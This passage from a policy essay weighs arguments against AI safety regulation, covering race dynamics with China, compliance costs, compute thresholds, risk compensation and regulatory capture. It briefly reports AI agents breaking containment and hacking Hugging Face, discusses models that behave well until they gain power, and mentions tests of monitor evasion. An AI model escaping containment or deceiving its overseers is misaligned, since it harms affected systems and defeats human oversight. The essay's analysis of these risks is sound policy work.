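A safety law applies equally to competitors in the same market, so this argument against such laws is mainly about foreign rivals and any domestic ones below the legal thresholds. A company's own safety framework can also cause it to lose its lead over domestic competitors, because they don't have to adopt it.

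A made-up example shows how large the safety benefit of a lead has to be. Suppose a rule makes a careful developer safer but lowers its chance of being first from 90% to 80%.

| | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the careful developer is first | 80% | 90% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it is first | 5% | 8% |
| Total risk, if a careless rival being first carries a 20% risk | 8% | 9.2% |
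| Total risk, if a careless rival being first carries a 50% risk | 14% | 12.2% |

The rule reduces the total risk if the rival carries a risk below 32% and increases it if the rival's risk is higher.

Let *p* be the careful developer's chance of being first with the rule and *q* its chance without it. Let *r* and *s* be the risk if that developer is first, with and without the rule, and *R* the risk if the rival is first. In general, repealing the rule lowers the total risk only if (*q* − *p*) × (*R* − *s*) is greater than *p* × (*s* − *r*). So besides showing that a race exists, a supporter of repeal has to show that the rule substantially lowers the careful developer's chance of being first, that the rival is much more dangerous, or that the rule does little for safety.

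Abiri thinks the argument for sacrificing regulation needs three premises, all of which he rejects:

1. A lead gained by moving faster lasts.
2. Safety rules slow development enough to matter in the race.
3. Being first brings more security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away.

### How long a lead lasts

People who expect a lead to last point to the obstacles rivals face. Frontier models need data centres worth billions of dollars, American export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips, and customers who have built a model into their products find it expensive to switch. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, also raises the possibility that an AI system that improves itself could turn a small lead into a very large one.

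Abiri answers with figures from Stanford University's *AI Index*, an annual review of the field. They come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The best American model scored 9.3% higher than the best Chinese model in January 2024, but only 1.7% higher in February 2025.

Those percentages are easier to understand as votes. The Arena uses a rating system like the one for chess, in which a model rated *d* points above another is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their matchups. For models rated around 1,300, a 9.3% gap is about 121 points, so users would prefer the American model about two times in three. A 1.7% gap is about 22 points, so they would prefer it only 53% of the time.

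Abiri adds that the gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it fell from 24.3 to 1.6. These two results are weak evidence that the lead has shrunk. When the best models can answer nearly every question on a test, the leader's score can barely rise, so rivals catch up on the test even if the leader is still improving faster.

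Those comparisons were out of date by late 2026, when the strongest public models were American and the best Chinese models were some months behind. Sacks's estimate of six to nine months is consistent with that gap, though it was his judgement, not a measurement. The gap also varied by task. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported in July that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American systems on several benchmarks. Kimi K3 was also the first Chinese model to top Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models on coding.

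The Arena percentages and Sacks's figures in months don't form a single trend, because a score gap measures the difference in quality at one moment, while a lead in months measures how long the follower takes to catch up. A developer six months behind can be far behind in ability when models improve quickly, but may look almost level in Arena scores if users can hardly tell two good answers apart.

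Abiri attributes the narrowing to how quickly AI knowledge spreads. Developers released 65.7% of new foundation models openly in 2023, up from 44.4% the year before. Researchers take their skills with them when they change jobs. Progress also becomes cheaper to copy. Matching the performance of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. DeepSeek reported training costs of about $6 million for a model comparable to one from OpenAI, though Abiri acknowledges that the full development cost was probably much higher.

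Export controls did not prevent this, and Abiri thinks they may have pushed Chinese engineers to use their chips more efficiently. He cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that the controls had reduced innovation at the affected firms. But the study covered chipmakers, so it could not show how much further Chinese AI developers would have got with unlimited chips.

All this supports the claim that rivals soon copy any particular ability, but Abiri is too quick to conclude from this that the leader loses its lead. A company can stay eight months ahead for years if it keeps advancing while others copy its earlier work. Whether the leader keeps its lead also matters more if AI begins to speed up AI research, because eight months could then bring as much progress as several years did before.

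Sacks and Abiri both consider the lead short, but Sacks concludes that there is no time to waste on regulation, while Abiri concludes that so brief a lead does not justify giving up safety. The figures are evidence against one version of Sacks's argument, that safety rules caused the lead to shrink. American developers lost most of their Arena lead while almost no binding safety rules applied to them. Sacks wrote in January 2025 that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies, but the order mainly required large developers to report to the government, and neither California's nor New York's law on frontier models existed while the gap was closing.

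### How much rules slow development

Whether a safety rule can lose a country its lead depends on what the rule delays. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China and a regulator takes one month to check each new model before release. The American lead in released products falls to seven months and stays there, because developers can train the next model while they wait. A rule that slows development itself keeps shrinking the lead. If it cuts the American pace by 10% while China's stays the same, China gains one month every ten months and catches up after 80 months. If it halves the American pace, China catches up after 16 months.

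No comparable figures exist for how much frontier AI laws slow development, so both sides use evidence from other fields. Vance cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in 2018. He said smaller firms faced endless compliance costs or the risk of massive fines, and that some had blocked European users.

Economists have found costs of this kind from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the law led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, compared European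 technology start-ups with American ones before and after the law took effect. They found that the European companies got fewer investment deals and less money in each.

These findings are serious, and Abiri only partly answers them. He cites Anu Bradford, a legal scholar who blames Europe's weakness in technology mainly on fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. She may be right about the main causes, but GDPR could still have made the weakness worse. The difference in who the laws cover is a better reason to doubt the comparison. GDPR covers even a one-person app business that handles personal data, while the strictest duties in California and New York apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can spread the cost of a compliance team over far more sales.

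American banking shows the same difference between small and large firms. Abiri cites work by Thomas Hogan and Scott Burns on banks' expenses after the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. He puts the added cost to the industry at more than $50 billion a year. He also reports that 90% of small banks said their compliance costs had risen, and that many had stopped offering mortgages or other products. Banks have an incentive to exaggerate in such surveys, but the pattern is plausible because many compliance costs are fixed. Vance concluded from that pattern that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask who would benefit from it.

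On the other side, Abiri's most relevant example is the regulatory sandbox at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, where selected companies test new products under supervision. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that companies raised about 15% more money after entering and were 50% more likely to raise any. Abiri also reports that the sandbox cut the time to authorisation by 40%, and that companies that completed testing received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The last comparison is the weakest, because the regulator chose which companies to admit, and those companies may have been more attractive to investors anyway.

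The sandbox made it easier for companies to get through existing rules, but this does not show that the rules themselves made the companies faster. OpenAI also asked for a sandbox, one that would protect participating companies from liability and state regulation. The evidence can therefore support exempting companies from rules as easily as designing them well.

Environmental law offers a more direct test of whether strict rules can help the companies that obey them. The economist Michael Porter proposed that well-designed standards prompt innovations that can repay the cost of compliance. Abiri writes that a meta-analysis by Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb covered 58 international studies and confirmed that environmental rules consistently drive innovation. In his footnote, however, he describes a different result, that strict but flexible regulation typically raises productivity. Another review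 he cites found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small.

For AI, the difference between more innovation and faster progress matters. A rule that made companies better at monitoring models would count as encouraging innovation, but it could still slow their work on more capable models. Abiri's example of Tesla, which grew up under California's zero-emission mandate, also does not show that safety rules would speed up AI progress. The mandate created demand for Tesla's electric cars, whereas a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities does not create customers for the model.

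Several of Abiri's other figures come from companies that sell related services, and they are weaker still:

- **IBM**, which sells tools for managing AI, reported that data-provenance standards cut its processing time by 58% for outside data and 62% for its own. This was an internal programme, not a law.
- **Accenture**, a consulting firm, found that 43% of organisations believed AI governance would help them expand their use of AI. That is an opinion about the future. Abiri cites it to show the benefits of international safety efforts that began in 2023, but the survey dates from 2022.
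- **AMPLYFI**, a market-intelligence company, published a figure that 57% of institutional investors saw regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for growth. Abiri presents it as early data on AI regulation, but it concerns digital assets, a category that includes cryptocurrencies.

The evidence on approval times is more useful, and some of it supports Sacks's argument. Abiri notes that the FDA's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022. He credits the improvement to clear procedures, fixed deadlines and enough resources. But even the faster review takes longer than the lead Sacks thinks America has over China. If an AI regulator took as long, Chinese developers could release equivalent models before their American rivals released theirs.

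China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require security assessments for services offered to the public. Baidu, the Chinese search company, reportedly held back its ERNIE chatbot for about six months while regulators completed the assessment. This account is third-hand, because Abiri relies on the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who relied on Chinese media. If it's accurate, waiting for official approval can use up most of a developer's lead over its rivals.

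China also requires checks before AI models are released, so American companies are not the only ones facing such rules. Regulators became faster once companies knew what to file, and Abiri writes that most leading Chinese models then cleared the process within weeks. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. Chinese developers closed most of the gap with American models on Arena while these rules were in force. They might have closed it even faster without them, and the rules mostly cover political content and public services rather than training. Still, a country can evidently catch up quickly while requiring checks before release.

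This evidence suggests that the California and New York laws probably would not make the United States lose its lead. A large developer can publish a safety framework and report incidents without delaying the training or release of a model. A licensing system with reviews lasting many months could cause the United States to lose its lead, especially if it also covered internal use. Trump's June 2026 order falls between the two. It requests a month of government access before release, which would use up between a ninth and a sixth of Sacks's estimated lead if companies waited the full month.

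At least one large developer that objects to restrictive policy still accepts some safety rules. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls the choice between over-regulation and no regulation a false one. It proposes a body that would help set standards and verify that developers have security practices and incident response plans before they release frontier models.

### Whether being first brings more security

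A lead of a few months could be valuable for defense. A developer whose model is the first to find flaws in widely used software can help companies repair them before attackers have a similar tool. A government with the best systems may also deter a rival from attacking. Abiri traces this idea to A.F.K. Organski, a political scientist who argued that a large imbalance of power makes war less likely, because the stronger side doesn't need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to.

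The defensive value of a lead depends on how the leading developer uses it. If it releases the model to everyone at once, attackers get the tool on the same day as defenders. A staged release, like Anthropic's of Mythos, gives defenders a head start. In this case the lead improves security because of a safeguard, and much of that benefit would be lost if competition pressed the developer to skip it.

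A country can also lose its lead through theft. Abiri points out that a rival that can copy a model's weights doesn't need to develop advanced AI itself, and that an intruder obtained details of OpenAI's internal AI work in 2023. Vance promised to protect American AI and chip technology from theft. A rule that makes developers secure their weights serves the same purpose, so weakening it would make a lead easier to lose. The EU requires such protection for the most powerful class of models it regulates. People who care most about staying ahead of China have a reason to keep such a rule, even if they oppose other safety rules.

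The example of the two developers assumes that the race ends once someone is first. If a careless rival gets the same ability six months later, by theft or by its own work, the world faces the rival's risk anyway. Being first only delays that danger unless the leader uses the six months to prevent the harm, for instance by strengthening defences or negotiating limits.

The argument also depends on the leader staying careful. Abiri cites researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who observed that competition after the release of ChatGPT pushed companies to compromise their own safety standards. In some mathematical models of such races, unsafe developers move faster. If speed itself makes a developer careless, removing rules to help the leader win reduces the difference in care between it and its rival. In the example above, that difference is the only reason to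 want the leader to win.

Abiri adds that rivals might act on a rumour that the other was close to AGI. He draws on *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which China steals an American model's weights, both countries speed up, and American officials make plans for strikes on data centres. The scenario shows how a race could become a military crisis, but it can't show how likely that is.

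How persuasive the argument is depends greatly on which catastrophe one fears. Sacks and Vance speak mostly about the danger that a hostile government will use AI to dominate others, and in that case it matters very much who is ahead. Abiri's argument about irreversible loss concerns the danger that nobody will be able to control the system. The developer's nationality offers no protection against that danger, because developers in a democracy could not control the system either. A lead would then help only if the developer used it to make the system controllable.

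### What delay would cost

Vance's case rests on AI's expected benefits as well as on China. He compared AI to the steam engine and predicted better medical treatment, higher wages and more productive workers. He said this new industrial revolution "will never come to pass" if overregulation deters innovators from taking risks. OpenAI likewise promised large productivity gains over the next decade and faster scientific discovery. It wanted to protect people's access to AGI from both autocratic governments and what it called "layers of laws and bureaucracy".

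Delay could do serious harm even if no rival existed. If an AI system would have found a treatment a year earlier, patients whom the treatment could have saved die during that year. Advocates of caution often treat waiting as reversible, which is true for a society as a whole, but these deaths are permanent.

The cost of a safety rule depends largely on whether it delays AI's benefits or prevents them. If AI would be worth $1 trillion a year, a rule that delays it by six months costs $500 billion. To justify that, the rule would have to reduce the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by at least five percentage points, or the chance of a $100 trillion one by half a point. The cost is higher if AI makes the economy grow faster, because the delay would then also lower output in every later year. It is far higher if the rule stops the technology altogether, as Vance feared, but no current American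 rule on frontier models comes close to doing that.

Neither Vance nor OpenAI offered a calculation of this kind. Vance said that safety concerns did not all "go out the window" but that "focus matters", and he wanted the focus to be on opportunity. He compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which was dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool for liberty in the right ones. Bove (2026) reported in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* that by January 2026 Sacks was warning that pessimism itself could lose the race. They treat the benefits as the normal result of progress and ask regulators to justify each delay. Abiri instead puts the burden of justification on those who would remove a precaution. When nobody can measure the benefits or the risk well, whether a rule survives can depend on which side has to justify its position.

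## The argument that safety rules fail or backfire

Some critics would oppose many AI safety rules even if there were no rival to compete with. They argue that a rule can fail because it covers the wrong models, or backfire because people respond to it by taking new risks. They also argue that a rule can concentrate power in a few large companies or in the government. Better drafting would answer some of these objections, but others, if correct, would apply to almost any rule.

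Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the fullest version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and people to stay in control of it. They extended the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify unusual government powers.

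Two policy writers share much of this scepticism. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defends "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can show serious harm. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan and now works at OpenAI, has argued that the law should target harmful conduct rather than models.

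### Restricting AI or preparing for it

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast two kinds of policy. Nonproliferation limits who can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licences or banning the release of model weights. Resilience makes society better able to withstand harm from any source, for example by repairing software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. They argue that nonproliferation can increase danger in the long run, for these reasons:

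- **Context.** A model often cannot tell whether a request is harmful. If someone asks for a persuasive email, the model doesn't know whether it is for marketing or for fraud. Safeguards inside the model therefore block legitimate users or miss determined attackers.
- **Leakage.** The techniques for building AI are widely known, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. A restriction buys a few months at most.
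- **Concentration.** While a restriction lasts, more products depend on fewer models and share their flaws. In the 2000s, worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Fewer researchers also have the deep access they need to study safety.
- **Neglect.** Governments that rely on a restriction invest less in other defences, so the damage is greater when someone leaks the weights or finds a cheaper way to train a model.

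Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. Automated tools that anyone can download have for years found software flaws faster than any human. Defenders used these tools more effectively than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

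A government can, however, restrict a model and prepare for its spread at the same time. A few months' delay is valuable if software companies use it to repair flaws, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could help in this way. They also concede that the US government has a poor record of investing in resilience. Removing a restriction would not in itself increase that investment, so a country could end up with neither restrictions nor resilience. Biology is a harder case than software because human vulnerabilities can't be fixed with a quick update. Kapoor and Narayanan would concentrate on the materials and equipment that an attacker needs, which is a sound defence if governments pay for it.

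Narayanan and Kapoor expect loss-of-control failures to show up early. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down long before anyone let it make important decisions. This reasoning fails if a model can behave well until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it. But they acknowledge that if superintelligence is coming, nonproliferation may be necessary, and some of their own proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make superintelligence harder to control. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, rejects their reassuring picture but still partly accepts their policies, arguing that defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up.

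Narayanan and Kapoor also reject calculations that multiply a small probability by an enormous loss. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions on a vast scale, to be speculative in the same sense, because the true risk may turn out to be zero. They conclude that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. However, the astronomers had seven years to take more measurements, and nobody knows how long AI regulators have to learn more about the risk.

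### Thresholds that cover the wrong models

A compute threshold is meant to identify the most dangerous models before anyone has tested them. California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave critics strong evidence that this threshold is in the wrong place. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

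| Training computation | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²⁵ operations | Duties for systemic risk apply only if the European Commission designates the model | Model falls outside the law |
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | The law presumes systemic risk | Model falls outside the law |
| Above 10²⁶ | The law presumes systemic risk | Law applies, with the strictest duties for developers earning over $500 million a year |

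Kaplan did not list the models below the threshold. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that they included Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 were above it. If he is right, Anthropic remains subject to California's law because it has trained at least one model above the threshold. But the law would not require it to publish a risk assessment for the smaller models, which many people use. A developer with no model above the threshold would have no duties under the law.

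Anthropic had expected its models to grow past the threshold. Willison (2025) reported in a March 2025 note that the company had said Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model but future models would be much bigger. Better training methods have since reduced the computation needed for a given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that the computation needed falls about sixfold a year. At that pace, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now would take 10²⁶/6^*t* after *t* years, and would fall below even the EU's threshold in about 15 months.

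Developers can also make a model more capable without much new training. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to do this that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending more computation when the model answers a question. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). California's law counts later training of the same model towards its total training computation. But none of the regimes that *Beyond Training* compared imposes a duty based on the computation a model uses to answer questions.

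Supporters of compute thresholds answer that the company that runs the data centre can check the developer's compute figure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can train frontier models, so the threshold exempts everyone else. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had already advised against using training computation alone, because it is a poor guide to how widely people will use a model. SB 53 followed the report's emphasis on disclosure but kept the compute threshold.

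Under the EU's law, the European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, based on criteria that include its test results, autonomy and number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. California has no equivalent, since its revenue test only narrows the law's coverage. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in a year and had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

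Kaplan's figure is therefore a strong objection to a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ and a reason to lower it or add a second trigger. It doesn't justify having no rule, because a law that misses most new models still covers some. These fixes have drawbacks, since a number in a statute goes out of date and an official who can designate models case by case has more power to abuse.

Safety rules can also fail because their reporting thresholds are too high. When OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A law that generally requires reports only after death or injury will not cover many of the near misses that regulators could learn from.

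### When protection encourages risk

Even a rule that covers the right models may backfire if people take more risks because they feel better protected, which is called risk compensation. If people do something *n* times and each time carries a chance *p* of an accident, they can expect *n* × *p* accidents. A safeguard that halves *p* reduces accidents only if *n* less than doubles. If monitoring halved the chance of an accident per task, but a company trusted it enough to give AI agents three times as many unsupervised tasks, the company could expect 50% more accidents.

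The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He studied American rules that required seat belts, padded dashboards and other devices in new cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without these devices, but Peltzman estimated that the rules had not reduced deaths. Some of his data suggested that the rules had saved people inside cars but caused more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if protected drivers took less care.

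Later researchers found smaller effects, or none. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied mandatory seat belt laws across the United States, using data on belt use. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and no significant evidence that belted drivers became more dangerous to others. But Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) found that professional racing drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. Racing drivers gain more from speed than commuters do, which may explain the difference.

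Frontier developers may resemble the racing drivers. They know which safeguards they have and they profit from doing more with their models, so they probably respond to safeguards by taking some extra risk, though nobody has measured how much. A safeguard would raise the total risk only if this extra risk exceeded the risk it removed, and even Peltzman concluded only that drivers had cancelled the benefit. A regulator can limit the problem by restricting the activity as well as requiring the safeguard, for example by capping how much access an AI agent has.

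### Rules that move the danger elsewhere

A rule can also reduce one risk and increase another. After the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, Germany shut down about half of its nuclear capacity and planned to close the rest. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha, used hourly data from power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open.

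"The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out" found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The 2019 working paper estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and put the total social cost at about $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 lowered this to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. The paper concluded that the phase-out was worthwhile only if one greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident. The deaths are estimated from research on pollution's health effects, because doctors cannot attribute individual deaths to the policy.

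The study is a warning about banning a technology without asking what will replace it. It doesn't count against ordinary reactor safety rules, which let the plants keep running. It is also hard to apply to AI. Researchers can estimate coal's toll because coal kills people every year, but the AI risks on both sides of the comparison are much less certain.

AI safety rules could plausibly backfire in computer security. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if developers train models to refuse to look for software flaws, defenders will lose a useful tool while serious attackers train their own models. A rule that let trusted defenders use models to find flaws would avoid much of this harm.

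Kaplan identified another version in response to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before further training. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss but scored 137, below o1 and o3. A limit on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Faisal reports that Kaplan also worried such a limit could push developers towards smaller models with heavier, and possibly less safe, training afterwards.

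Kaplan remained open to limits and proposed combining a measure of the finished model's ability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that developers could game a limit on loss, but think it would still be better than nothing and could be part of a larger set of limits.

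### Large companies and state power

Regulation can also protect the companies it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. Each company in a small industry gains enough from a favourable rule to pay for lobbyists, while each member of the public loses too little to fight back. An established AI developer might therefore welcome a costly licence that keeps out new competitors. Customers would then depend on fewer models, the concentration that worries Narayanan and Kapoor.

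This objection is strong against a licence that every developer needs, but weaker against the California and New York laws, whose strictest duties do not apply to smaller companies. Capture can also weaken rules as easily as create them. New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models after the technology industry lobbied against the bill. Someone who fears that companies will write the rules has equal reason to be suspicious when companies ask to repeal them.

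Other critics worry more about the power that enforcing safety rules would give the state. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), Thierer warned that policing AI worldwide could require mass surveillance and even military force. Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons, which took an international inspectorate, a treaty and decades of diplomacy to control, even though bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, so they expect governments to demand ever more control over what people may build and publish.

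Critics of AI safety rules point out that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing his own. Courts and officials later lifted most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. If the restrictions had stayed in place, everyone might have been less secure.

Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary an intervention is by asking whether it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making law. A published statute such as SB 53 does better on the last test than the unpublished federal framework for reviewing models before release. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the dispute began when Anthropic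 sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not need an AI safety law to make the designation. Repealing safety laws would therefore leave such powers in place, while a statute with clear limits and a right of appeal might restrain them.

### A climb to Armageddon

The most radical objection comes from three philosophers who accept that AI threatens humanity. In *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024), Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so a helpful bystander may turn a broken ankle into a death. They think safety measures may do the same for AI, and they set out the argument in four premises:

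1. **Certain failure.** A safety failure will happen. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison.** We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
4. **Common decency.** We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

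It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't grow more dangerous over time.

One reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call optimism, is that failure isn't certain, because safety may improve faster than danger grows. In *On Controllability of AI (2020)*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy takes the opposing view that "every security system will eventually fail". But most security failures kill nobody, so his principle doesn't establish that one will kill 10,000 people.

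The argument can hold even if safeguards aren't certain to fail. Suppose that without safeguards an early model would kill 20,000 people, and that with them a later model would kill 2 million unless the safeguards prevented failure altogether. If the chance of complete prevention is *c*, the expected number of deaths with safeguards is (1 − *c*) × 2 million, which is below 20,000 only if *c* is more than 99%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can be so reliable, because it depends on fallible programmers and regulators, and because precise protection is harder to achieve than random damage. Even if AI also strengthened the defences, disaster could occur during a brief period when the danger outpaced them.

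Another reply targets the second premise. It says that people could limit the damage from a failure, as a net under the climber would, so that a higher fall need not be a worse one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation can fail too, that undoing damage is often harder than causing it, and that a measure meant to soften a failure may also delay it until AI is more powerful. But they accept that some measures could be a great idea, namely those that work like handles fixed to the rock, which would help the climber go higher and also let her slow her fall. The permanent limits that Stix and colleagues want on an AI system's tools and access work in this way, because they restrict what a failing system can do.

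Cappelen and colleagues call the remaining replies holism, because they depend on what happens after the first failure. People might learn from a serious failure, or AI's benefits might outweigh even a final disaster. In one example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much larger, but is plainly right. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the AI case is less certain, since a small early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a larger one. They also suggest that visible safety could attract investment and bring the final disaster sooner.

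They present holism as a challenge to the third premise, but the terrorist example undermines the second by showing that a larger first disaster can be part of a better outcome overall. "Getting worse" is the weakest premise for this reason. The climber's first fall ends her climb, whereas an AI disaster that killed 20,000 people might not end AI development. If developers carried on, the later disaster could still happen, and leaving out the safeguards would have added the early deaths without preventing any others.

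The argument can work if the early disaster persuades people to stop making AI more powerful. Whether it works if they only become more careful is less clear, because their new precautions would also be safety measures that let AI grow more powerful before it failed. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of the disaster. Such rules limit how powerful AI becomes, so the third premise doesn't apply to them. Someone who accepts the whole argument has reason to oppose safeguards that make further development possible, but also to support much stricter limits than those in any American law on frontier models.

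### Rules that the critics accept

Few of these critics oppose every rule. Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and the spread of AI a "false tradeoff". They support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. They expect these measures to help whether AI turns out to be ordinary or extraordinary. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, adds that their argument does not apply to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

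Ball's position also depends on the rule. He strongly opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, but credited the drafters of its successor, SB 53, with restraint and a realistic view of the technology. He later advised on *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of how to implement SB 53. The study describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments risk entrenching a bad policy if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that lawmakers can use when writing later laws.

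By these standards, some of the changes since 2025 are easier to defend than others. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust powers like New York's abandoned ban on releasing dangerous models, because officials would have had to judge a risk before it materialised. Biden's order mainly required developers to share information with the government, which is much closer to what they support. Overriding the California and New York laws would also remove incident reports and published safety frameworks, which are some of the evidence that could show whether the critics are right.

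## What developers do when no law binds them

Repealing a safety rule makes little difference if developers would take the same precautions without it. Economists and philosophers have modelled when developers would do this, and the largest companies' conduct since 2025 offers some evidence. Those companies loosened some of their own policies, but they also held back models they could legally have trained or released.

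### A race between two developers

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of ability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is one minus the winner's level of safety, so a winner that chose 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

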